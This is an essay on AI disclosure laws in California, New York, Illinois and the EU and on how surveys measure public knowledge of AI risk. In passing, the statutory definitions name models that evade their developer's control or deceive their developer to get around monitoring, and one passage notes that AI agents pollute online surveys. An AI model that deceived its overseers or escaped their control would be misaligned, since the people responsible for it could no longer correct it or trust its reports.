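# Mandated AI Disclosures and Public Understanding of AI Risk

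## What AI developers must disclose, and to whom

Mandated disclosure is information that an organisation must by law give to the public or to an authority. Governments have long required it of food makers, drug companies, chemical plants and firms that sell shares. More recently they have extended it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws under which these companies must document the dangers of their models, explain how they manage those dangers and report serious incidents. Some of this material goes on a public website. Much of the rest goes only to a government office, which affects how much the laws can teach the public about AI risk.

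The American laws trace back to SB 1047, a California bill that would have regulated the largest models more heavily. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked a group of experts for an alternative. The group reported in June 2025, and SB 53 put its recommendations into law. Committee staff of the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum in *California's SB 53*, offered it as a blueprint for other states.

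Two states, New York and Illinois, took up the offer. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement for its text on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that goes further than the other two by requiring outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Otherwise the three laws follow one template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026, Capitol News Illinois).

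### Four kinds of document

Four kinds of document recur in these laws, and companies' labels for them overlap. A model card briefly describes one trained model: who made it, what it is for, how it scored on tests and where it does badly. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019. A system card describes the model as people use it in a product, together with the filters, tools and standing instructions around it. It usually includes the results of safety tests, the dangers that remain and the safeguards against them. The state laws use the term "transparency report", but a developer may put the required contents in a system card or a model card instead.

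A safety framework describes a company's procedures, so it outlasts any one model. The state laws call it a frontier AI framework and define it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". An incident report is a notice that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm.

A developer worried about biological weapons uses its framework to set out in advance which test results would count as dangerous and what it would then do. Its system card, published on the day a model is released, gives that model's results. If somebody later uses the model in an attack, the developer writes an incident report, which the public will probably never read.

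### Whom the laws cover, and for which risks

California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to these large developers. The definitions appear in SB 53 (reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and legislators repeated them almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois law covers Anthropic and OpenAI, among other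 companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

The European Union's AI Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers providers from any country that put a model on the European market. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. They also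 warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years if the Commission did not change it.

Disclosure duties depend on the kind of risk as well as the size of the company. Under the state laws, the published assessments concern "catastrophic risk," meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

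Much of what people might mean by AI risk falls outside that definition. These acts do not require developers to publish anything about lost jobs, biased decisions, faked videos or users who grow dependent on a chatbot, and harm that builds up across many small cases does not count either. The European definition is looser and includes serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so in principle a provider has more to assess.

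### What developers must publish

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must post its framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its website and cover ten topics in it. These include its capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and its handling of risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. New York's wording is slightly stricter. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

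Developers must publish the transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers have to provide little more than basic product information: a web address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize, but need not publish in full, their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under the framework. A developer may redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. Nobody may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

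These acts require a public transparency report only when a company "deploys" a model, which they define as making it available to a third party for use. A company therefore does not have to publish a report on a model that only its own researchers use, however capable the model is.

Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which should help researchers compare companies. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, then publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company and must see the unredacted documents, although the company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor judges whether the company complied with its disclosure and framework duties. A clean audit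 shows that the developer followed its procedures, but does not by itself show that the model is safe.

The European rules require AI developers to disclose more to regulators than to the public. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content used to train it, a duty that the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists alongside those on technical documentation and copyright. Providers must give the technical documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request and to firms that build on the model. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also promise to publish summaries of their risk frameworks and model reports (the code's counterpart to system cards), but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They need not publish a summary of a model report if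 the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model.

That condition can keep a company's forecasts of risk from the public. The code requires a framework to include estimates of when the company expects to build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. Few facts would be more useful to an outsider trying to judge where the technology is heading. The AI Office receives these estimates, but a public summary could properly omit them as commercially sensitive.

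### What goes only to an authority

All three states keep developers' incident reports confidential. California gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. New York's reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's go to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also file reports. Developers' reports are exempt from public records laws, and the final section of California's SB 53 includes a finding that the act imposes a "limitation on the public's right of access" to official writings (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025).

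The definition of a critical safety incident is also tight. It covers four things:

- access to, or tampering with or theft of, a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output), if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

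Copying the weights without hurting anyone is not an incident of the first kind. A model that broke into another company's servers and did a few million dollars of damage probably wouldn't meet the definition either, unless it had also deceived its developer in the way the last item describes.

Large developers in the three states must also send the authority a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Information about unreleased models therefore leaves the company, but only a small number of officials may see it.

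The public can expect an annual digest from the state offices, which must report anonymised and aggregated information about incidents to the legislature and the governor. The reports begin on 1 January 2027 in California, on 1 January 2028 in New York and by 1 January 2029 in Illinois. They must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. If incidents are rare, readers may learn very little from an anonymised total. New York's office may also consider further publication requirements, including for information after an incident.

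In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code sets specific deadlines, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Serious harm to mental health must be reported, as must the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is injured. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the incident's resolution. These reports are far more detailed than the "short and plain statement" that the American forms ask for. The code contains no promise to publish them, and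 the AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to what companies send to the AI Office.

| Regime | What developers must publish | What goes only to an authority |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency report with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Incident reports (15 days); summaries of risk from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Incident reports (72 hours); summaries of risk from internal use |
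| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the yearly audit | Incident reports (72 hours); summaries of risk from internal use |
| EU, AI Act and code | Summary of training content; summaries of framework and model reports where necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk | Full framework and model reports; incident reports (2 to 15 days) |

Only two of the four regimes bind developers as of December 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Europe's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The July 2026 amendments gave companies more time on other parts of the act but left these duties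 unchanged (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, large developers must file a statement of identity and ownership from the same date, and the framework and audit duties start a year later. Any effect on public knowledge that surveys could have detected by now must therefore come from the rules in California or Europe, or from what companies did voluntarily.

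The state penalties are modest for the industry. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. New York and Illinois allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Private citizens cannot sue under the New York and Illinois acts, and in California only the attorney general can recover the penalty. Europe's maximum is much higher. Article 101 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

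### What lawmakers hoped disclosure would do

In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators wrote that the law should "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks and harms" from the most advanced systems. They noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but judged the reporting too uneven. They concluded that mandatory, standardised reporting was necessary to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. New York's legislators adopted nearly the same sentence. The SB 53 findings treat incident reports differently, as a way for public authorities to learn promptly of emerging dangers, and mention the public only as the people those authorities protect.

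According to the California findings, public trust in AI would also "significantly benefit" from access to information and greater awareness of what frontier models can do. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, the European Commission likewise named public trust among its aims for a related duty to report incidents with high-risk AI systems. But informing the public can conflict with building trust, since a frank account of a failed safety test would leave its readers better informed and quite possibly less trusting.

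Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) give SB 53 another purpose in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed. In their reading, SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check the claims. This reading carries some weight because one of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group whose recommendations the act puts into law.

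On that view, SB 53 could succeed even if voters learned nothing from it. A few dozen expert readers in the right offices would be enough, and the confidential channels would be a strength because companies can be more candid in them. But the legislature also hoped, according to its findings, that the public would receive timely and accurate information. That would require much more, because technical documents on company websites would somehow have to inform the beliefs of people who will mostly never visit those sites.

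### The argument from disclosure to public knowledge

Legislators did not spell out that route. Put as a chain of premises, the case for it goes like this:

1. The duties make new and relevant information about AI risk public.
2. That information reaches people.
3. The people it reaches understand it.
4. Understanding it makes their beliefs about AI risk more accurate.

Therefore the duties raise what the public knows about AI risk.

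The word "new" matters in the first premise because the leading developers published frameworks and system cards before any law required them to. The duties contribute only the difference between what companies publish now and what they would have published anyway. The second premise does not require members of the public to read system cards themselves. A journalist, researcher, campaigner or official can read one and pass on the substance, which is presumably how most people who learn anything from these documents learn it. The fourth premise is separate from the third because a person can understand a test result and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, for instance by taking a model's behaviour in a contrived experiment as a forecast of what it will do next week.

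The share of people who benefit shrinks at each step of such a chain. Suppose that developers publish something useful, that one adult in ten comes across it, that half of those understand it, and that half of those who understand it move their beliefs closer to the evidence. One adult in forty ends up better informed. These figures are invented, but the second premise deserves particular suspicion because, however clear the documents become, the share of people who benefit cannot exceed the share the information reaches.

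If a premise is false, this argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true because disclosure might inform the public in another way. A regulator could read a confidential report and issue a warning, or legislators could use a hearing to get a plain-language explanation of what a redacted summary had left unclear.

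## What public knowledge of AI risk is, and how it is measured

That argument concludes with a claim about what the public knows. Surveys of public knowledge can measure at least four different things, and a disclosure law could change any one of them without changing the others.

Awareness is having heard of something, and pollsters usually measure it by asking people whether they have. Concern is how worried a person is about a risk, regardless of how much they know about it. Factual knowledge is the ability to correctly answer questions that have checkable answers. Accuracy of risk beliefs is how closely a person's beliefs about a risk's likelihood and severity match the evidence.

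Suppose a pollster phones two people, Ruth and Daniel. Ruth has heard a great deal about AI but cannot name any result from a safety test. Daniel reads system cards and knows which models reached which danger thresholds. Both say they have heard "a lot" about AI risk, so they score the same on awareness. Ruth rates her concern at ten out of ten, while Daniel rates his at two. On a quiz of five factual questions, Ruth scores zero and Daniel scores five.

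These numbers don't measure whose beliefs are more accurate, which depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the evidence points to a substantial chance of catastrophe, Ruth's beliefs are more accurate, perhaps because she trusts a niece who works in the field. In that case, Daniel could get all five facts right and still worry far too little.

For the same reason, a rise in public worry after a disclosure law took effect would be weak evidence that the law had informed anyone, since a frightening film could also raise worry. A system card that described thorough tests and good results might leave readers better informed and less worried.

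Two measures of worry can give different results. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked 139 students, most of them in computing programmes at one American university, to rate their concern about twelve named risks, such as bias and loss of privacy. The students also rated how risky ten applications seemed, including a platform that ranks job applicants, without being told what the danger might be. They expressed much more concern about the named risks than about the applications. Students who specialised in AI worried more than the others about the named risks but saw less risk in the applications. Yu and colleagues call this "risk underappreciation", which assumes that the lower ratings were mistaken. But there is no correct risk rating for applicant-ranking platforms in general, so the specialists may have had better reasons to be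 less worried.

### How political scientists test knowledge

Political scientists have spent decades on a similar problem, and their standard tool is the knowledge battery, a short set of factual questions that gives each person a score. In *Measuring Political Knowledge*, Delli Carpini and Keeter (1993) described building one. They asked 111 political scientists what an average citizen ought to know, wrote 42 questions, and put them to 610 American adults by telephone in 1989. They discarded three questions that performed badly. For the rest, they measured difficulty as the share of people who answered correctly, and calculated how well a correct answer to each question predicted a person's score on the others.

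The questions varied widely in difficulty. While 96 percent of respondents knew the length of a presidential term and 74 percent could name the vice president, only 34 percent knew what majority Congress needs to override a veto, and 12 percent could describe Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste. Five questions accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in the full score, so many later surveys use a five-question index, which covers the vice president, the veto majority, control of the House of Representatives, judicial review and which party is more conservative.

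A test this short can work because people who know one part of national politics tend to know the others. But Delli Carpini and Keeter warned that this might not hold for narrow subjects such as tax codes, and in other surveys they found that knowledge of state and local politics was distinct from knowledge of national politics. The capability thresholds in an AI company's safety framework are at least as narrow a subject as a tax code. Researchers therefore cannot infer what a person knows about AI risk from a general civics score, and need to ask about AI risk directly.

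They also need to decide how recent the facts should be. Barabas, Jerit and colleagues (2014), in *The Question(s) of Political Knowledge*, sorted 335 questions from 31 American surveys by topic and by age. "General" questions concerned institutions and people in government, while "policy-specific" questions concerned what governments do. Facts that had become true within the 100 days before a survey were called surveillance facts, and older ones static facts. In a December 2008 survey, for example, Barack Obama's nomination of Hillary Clinton as secretary of state was a surveillance fact.

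Education mattered far more for general questions than for policy questions. Compared with a high-school diploma, a college degree raised the chance of a right answer by 27 percentage points for static general facts and 25 points for recent ones, but by 12 points for static policy facts and only 7 for recent ones. For recent general facts, the chance of a right answer was 55 points higher on the topics with the most news coverage than on those with the least. For recent policy facts, it was an estimated 18 points lower, with a margin of error that just reached zero.

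Heavy coverage was associated with no visible gain in knowledge of recent policy facts. This is discouraging because those facts are the closest match to what disclosure laws produce, such as the results in a new system card. The coverage may still have taught people something. Journalists may give the most space to complicated policies, and people would then score badly on those topics however good the reporting was.

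### Guessing, "don't know" and looking it up

Respondents supply their own answer to an open question and pick one from a list for a closed question. Delli Carpini and Keeter found both formats among their best and worst questions. Questions that asked for a number or a percentage did poorly in either format, though one about the unemployment rate was an exception. Closed questions are quicker to ask and score, but people can get them right by luck.

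There is a standard correction for this. Let k be the share of people who know the answer, m the number of options and p the share who answer correctly. Everyone who knows the answer gets it right, and the others guess, with a 1 in m chance of success. So p = k + (1 − k)/m, and solving for k gives:

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

If 40 percent of people answer a four-option question correctly, then k, the share who knew the answer, is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 20 percent. Out of every 100 people, 20 knew the answer and 20 of the other 80 guessed it correctly.

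The formula assumes that people who don't know the answer choose at random among all the options, but they often don't. Someone who can rule out two of the four has a 50 percent chance of guessing correctly, which makes k too high. k is too low if people firmly believe a wrong answer, because they have no chance of choosing the right one. If only 15 percent choose the right answer out of four, the formula gives minus 13 percent, which is impossible and suggests that one of the wrong options matches a common false belief.

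Correcting for guesses also magnifies sampling error. Suppose that pollsters question 1,000 people before a disclosure law takes effect and another 1,000 afterwards, and that about 40 percent answer a four-option question correctly each time. The margin of error on the change in k is then nearly 6 percentage points. If one adult in forty learned the answer because of the law, as in the hypothetical chain of premises above, the two polls would probably not detect the change. Each poll would need more than 5,000 people just to bring the margin of error down to the size of the effect.

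Questioning the same people twice can also miss learning, because a person who guesses correctly in the first round and has learned the answer by the second shows no gain. In the simulations in *Measuring Learning in Informative Processes*, the observed gain was only weakly correlated with how much people had learned, while their score afterwards was quite strongly correlated with it. This favours comparing people who have seen a disclosure with similar people who have not, rather than relying on each person's improvement.

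Pollsters can reduce guessing by making it easy to answer "don't know". Delli Carpini and Keeter did so by telling respondents that many people could not answer the questions. But people differ in how readily they admit ignorance. Lee and Matsuo (2017) note in *Decomposing Political Knowledge* that men guess more often than women, so men appear to know more even where their knowledge is equal. The formula can also underestimate knowledge when people answer "don't know". If 40 percent choose the right answer and the other 60 percent say they don't know, nobody has chosen a wrong answer, and the formula's estimate of 20 percent is almost certainly too low.

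Lee and Matsuo propose asking people how confident they are in each answer. Confidence separates the uninformed, who have no real belief, from the misinformed, who are sure of something false. In an online survey in Britain, they found that misinformed people were as politically active as well-informed people. The difference also matters for disclosure, because a person with no idea whether AI companies test their models for help with weapons can find out from one news story, but someone convinced that the companies never test anything may dismiss the same story as public relations.

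People taking online surveys can look up the answers. Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2020) found that when respondents did so, knowledge scores became weaker predictors of traits that should accompany knowledge, such as political engagement. In their simulations, the rates of searching observed in earlier studies were enough to make the scores less valid.

Some respondents to online surveys may now be AI agents. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents took an online survey written for people. The survey was about how people understand AI, and it included a visual illusion meant to catch bots. An agent would presumably do very well on a factual quiz about AI risk, and a few hundred agents could make the public look much better informed than it is. Telephone and face-to-face interviews avoid most of this problem but cost more.

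### Which facts matter

Some political scientists think these tests ask for the wrong facts, however well researchers design them. Arthur Lupia argued in 2006 that the questions reflect the outlook of "a select set of academics, journalists, and politicos", an objection that Ahlstrom-Vij quotes and answers in *Political Knowledge*. Lupia considers a voter competent if she makes the choice she would have made with the best available information. She may do that without knowing the chief justice's name, so not knowing it reveals little about her competence.

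A voter might use shortcuts to decide which policies to support. If she knows nothing about economic policy, she can follow the party she trusts. In the same way, a voter who has never heard of a capability threshold can back a bill on AI safety because she learns that a scientist she respects supports it.

Michael Schudson, a historian of American citizenship, described a related ideal, the "monitorial" citizen. According to Barabas and colleagues, Schudson held that people can take an intelligent part in public affairs by scanning the news rather than studying it. They need to notice when a product they own has been recalled or when a danger is growing. A monitorial citizen would need very little from an AI system card, as long as she heard about any alarming results.

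Ahlstrom-Vij replies that the claim about shortcuts can be tested. Researchers record each person's knowledge score, political preferences and background. They estimate how preferences vary with knowledge among people of similar background, then predict what everyone would have preferred with a perfect score. If shortcuts worked, the predictions would match people's actual preferences. But for Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the predicted vote differed from the result by 4.3 percentage points. Scott Althaus found an average difference of 6.5 points across many American survey questions.

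This is decent evidence against the strongest claims for shortcuts, though it cannot show that knowledge alone causes the difference. People who score highly may also be more interested in politics or differ in temperament. If a model controls only for traits such as age and income, its estimate of the effect of knowledge would include any effects of interest and temperament.

The other reply is that a good question only has to indicate what else people know. Nobody needs to know the chief justice's name, but people who know it usually know a lot of more useful things. This defence is weaker for AI risk, because a question works this way only while people pick up the answer by following the subject. If one startling test result becomes a joke on social media, millions will know it, and knowing it will no longer indicate that they know anything else about AI risk.

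For disclosure laws, Lupia's objection applies more to the choice of topics than to testing itself. California's legislators set out to inform the public, so it is fair to check whether people learned anything, even if what they learned changes no votes. But a test drawn only from the documents these laws require would cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a warehouse worker who can explain in detail how scheduling software has changed her job could still score zero.

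### Testing what people know about AI

The easiest way to measure knowledge of AI is to ask people how much they know. *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026) asked 330 people whether they had heard of tools such as ChatGPT, when they first did, and how well they understood what the tools do. In *MAILS* (2023), a more detailed questionnaire tested on 300 German-speaking adults, respondents also judge themselves, rating their ability to use, understand and detect AI, among other skills.

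Those judgements are a poor guide to test scores. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had 288 Taiwanese teachers rate themselves and take a test. The teachers rated statements such as "I am always cautious about the misuse of AI technology." In one test question, they had to choose which of four classroom tasks based on a video game suited a chatbot with a high "temperature", a setting that makes its output more varied. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated. Some teachers overrated themselves, some underrated themselves, and others were about right.

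*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three other comparisons and found an average correlation of 0.055 between self-ratings and test scores, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Self-ratings therefore account for about 0.3 percent of the variation in test scores. The exact figure is uncertain because the three studies came from one research programme and the largest reported slightly inconsistent statistics. But even at the top of the margin of error, 0.156, self-ratings would account for only 2.4 percent of the variation. An increase in the number of survey respondents who say they understand AI risk should therefore not count as evidence that public understanding has improved.

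Objective AI literacy tests avoid this problem. The test in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) has 51 questions on subjects such as how AI works, how to recognise it and what ethical problems it raises. A later short version has 12 questions, and half of a sample of 2,131 German-speaking adults scored 8 or less, according to Verí. The same review describes a test that Klein-Avraham and colleagues gave to 800 adults in Israel. People who knew more about AI's effects on society, and about how to judge its output, tended to trust generative AI less. That fits the suspicion that informing the public can conflict with building its trust.

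These tests mostly cover facts that rarely change. They could show whether a reader has the background to follow a system card, but somebody could get full marks without having heard any AI news for a year.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) built the survey in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* around stories. The survey covers twelve "failure modes", recurring ways in which generative AI goes wrong, such as inventing facts, misusing personal data or helping somebody with bad intentions. For each, they wrote two scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, many of them based on reported incidents. In one, Waso cites a nonexistent law to somebody in a fence dispute. In another, it suggests a recipe containing nuts for a friend with a nut allergy.

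Each scenario came in two versions, and each participant saw one version of one scenario. One version described only what the person was using Waso for, and participants who saw it had to say what might go wrong and how likely it was. The other also described the failure, and participants judged how likely something similar was in the real world. Everyone then described a possible consequence, estimated its likelihood and said who should deal with such harms.

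Eight experts in responsible AI checked the scenarios, with four reviewing each one. They first chose which failure modes they thought the scenario showed, then read the researchers' explanation and said whether they agreed. At least three of the four agreed for 21 of the 24 scenarios. The researchers moved two of the remaining three to a different category and settled the last one among themselves. This is a fairly lenient check, because experts are more likely to agree when they have seen the intended answer. The experts also judged only whether a scenario illustrated its failure mode, and none supplied a correct figure for how likely the failure was.

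In August 2025 the researchers gave the survey to 960 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. When participants had to say what could go wrong, they mentioned poor-quality output in 28 percent of answers and invented facts in 27 percent. Very few answers mentioned malicious use or how companies collect data. Li and colleagues conclude that people notice the failures they can see in a chatbot's answers but are often unaware of those that arise earlier, in a company's decisions about design and release.

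This is encouraging for disclosure, since outsiders cannot see a company's decisions without it. One participant suggested that every user should receive a disclosure of the harms AI could cause. But the evidence that people are unaware of a risk is weaker than the evidence that they are aware of one. Someone who mentions wrong answers when asked about a trivia night may still know that criminals use chatbots. The researchers point out that most scenarios cast the participant as the user, which makes misuse less likely to come to mind.

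The sample was also far from typical, since 85 percent of participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 percent of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey from the same year. The survey had 48 versions, and only about 20 people saw each one. The results can show how the method works, but they can't be used to estimate what Americans know.

The scenarios are closer than a literacy test to what people would need in daily life, and they let participants raise dangers that the researchers had not listed, but they are much harder to score. They also deal with everyday mishaps, while the American state laws deal with mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. A person could learn a lot from a system card's chapter on biological weapons and still give the same answer about the nut allergy. Researchers could adapt the method by basing new scenarios on the tests and incidents that companies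 disclose.

### Why AI risk is harder to test than civics

The Constitution specifies the majority needed to override a veto, but no document establishes how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ widely. Experts can disagree even about what has gone wrong in a simple story. For example, one expert who checked the Waso scenarios doubted that any use of a general-purpose chatbot could count as "unanticipated".

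The way researchers ask also changes the answers. In a survey that Li and colleagues describe, Tolsdorf and colleagues asked people about a list of risks, and people thought most of them were unlikely. Participants who read about Waso thought most of the failures and harms were likely. Nobody can say which group was more accurate, because there is no agreed answer on how likely these risks are.

Researchers can compare people's beliefs with the record when harms are common enough to count. Participants in the Waso study tended to rate physical harms as less likely than other kinds, and physical harms were the rarest type in a collection of publicly reported incidents. No such record exists for catastrophes that have not happened, but researchers can ask for forecasts and score them later. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a certain company will report a dangerous capability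 by the end of 2027, and Daniel thinks there is a 5 percent chance. A common penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the company reports the capability, Ruth's penalty is 0.01 and Daniel's is about 0.90. If it does not, hers is 0.81 and his is 0.0025. It takes many such questions to separate judgement from luck, and the forecasts that matter most may take decades to resolve.

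Factual questions can avoid disagreement among experts by asking what a company reported rather than what is true. "Did the company report that its model could help a novice build a weapon?" has a checkable answer even if half the experts think the company was wrong.

But these facts go out of date. Researchers could repeat the same political questions for years because the veto rule has stood for more than two centuries and the same party controlled the House of Representatives from 1955 to 1995. A question about a company's newest model may have a different answer within months. Researchers can attach a date and ask about, say, models released in 2025, but over time the question will test memory more than whether people follow the news. They can also keep the wording and let the correct answer change, as they do when they ask for the name of the vice president. This is better for tracking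 the public over time, although the question may become easier or harder each time the answer changes.

The facts are also likely to be obscure. Suppose that 2 percent of adults know a certain test result and the rest guess at random. On a four-option question, 26.5 percent would answer correctly. In a poll of 1,000 people, the margin of error after correcting for guessing would be nearly 4 points, about twice the 2 percent being measured. With an open question that nobody could guess, the margin would be less than 1 point. Open questions therefore suit facts that hardly anyone knows, though they take longer to score.

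### Questions for readers of the disclosures

The five questions below follow from these points. Pollsters would keep the wording fixed and take the correct answers from the documents available on the day the survey began.

1. When Anthropic released its newest model, what did it conclude about the model's ability to help somebody make a biological weapon? (It ruled out serious help; it could not rule it out; it confirmed it; it did not test for it.)
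2. Name an organisation, other than the company itself, that tested OpenAI's newest model for dangers before its release.
3. In safety tests, did Google's newest model ever deceive the people who were testing it? (Yes; no; the company did not report on this.)
4. What was the most recent important change to OpenAI's safety framework, and what reason did the company give for it?
5. How many critical safety incidents did California count in its latest annual report? (None; 1 to 9; 10 to 99; 100 or more.)

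Most of these questions draw on information that California's law requires large developers to publish. The fifth question will have no answer until the state publishes its first annual report, due in 2027. That question offers ranges because people are bad at recalling exact numbers. A person who learned an answer from a newspaper would count as knowing it, since the argument for disclosure doesn't require people to read the disclosures themselves.

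The third question is the weakest, because anyone who distrusts AI companies will say yes. Pollsters could find out how serious this problem is by running a pilot test with people who understand AI well but have seen neither the documents nor any coverage of them. If those people beat chance on the third question, it is measuring shrewdness or suspicion as well as exposure to the disclosure. It would also help to add a sixth question about a made-up finding, to see how many people claim to remember it.

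## Whether the duties make new and relevant information public

A pollster could ask those five questions and find that people know a good deal about the disclosures, but that would not show that the laws achieved anything. Companies might have published the same information anyway, and if so, the first premise of the argument for disclosure fails.

SB 53 changes little for the leading developers because they can satisfy it with the kind of system cards they already published, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Staff of the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the documents and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer with weak methods can therefore comply by describing them accurately.

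A mandate could still extend disclosure to companies that publish little, set what a card must contain, or punish false statements. How much it adds depends on what companies publish voluntarily.

### What companies published without a law

Even leading developers were inconsistent in publishing model documentation in 2025. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and took about three weeks to publish a model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. SB 53 requires a report no later than the day of release, so similar delays would now breach the law for any model above its threshold.

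The broadest measure of voluntary disclosure is an index that researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have run since 2023. They score companies on 100 indicators covering a model's training data, computing power, risks and use. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

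Some of that fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced some indicators, made others harder to satisfy, and added four companies, which scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. The other nine companies averaged about 49, so the four additions account for roughly half of the drop.

Seven of the nine companies that the researchers had scored before received lower transparency scores, including OpenAI (down 14 points), Meta (down 29) and Mistral (down 37). The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the pattern to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, because there is no industry-wide incentive.

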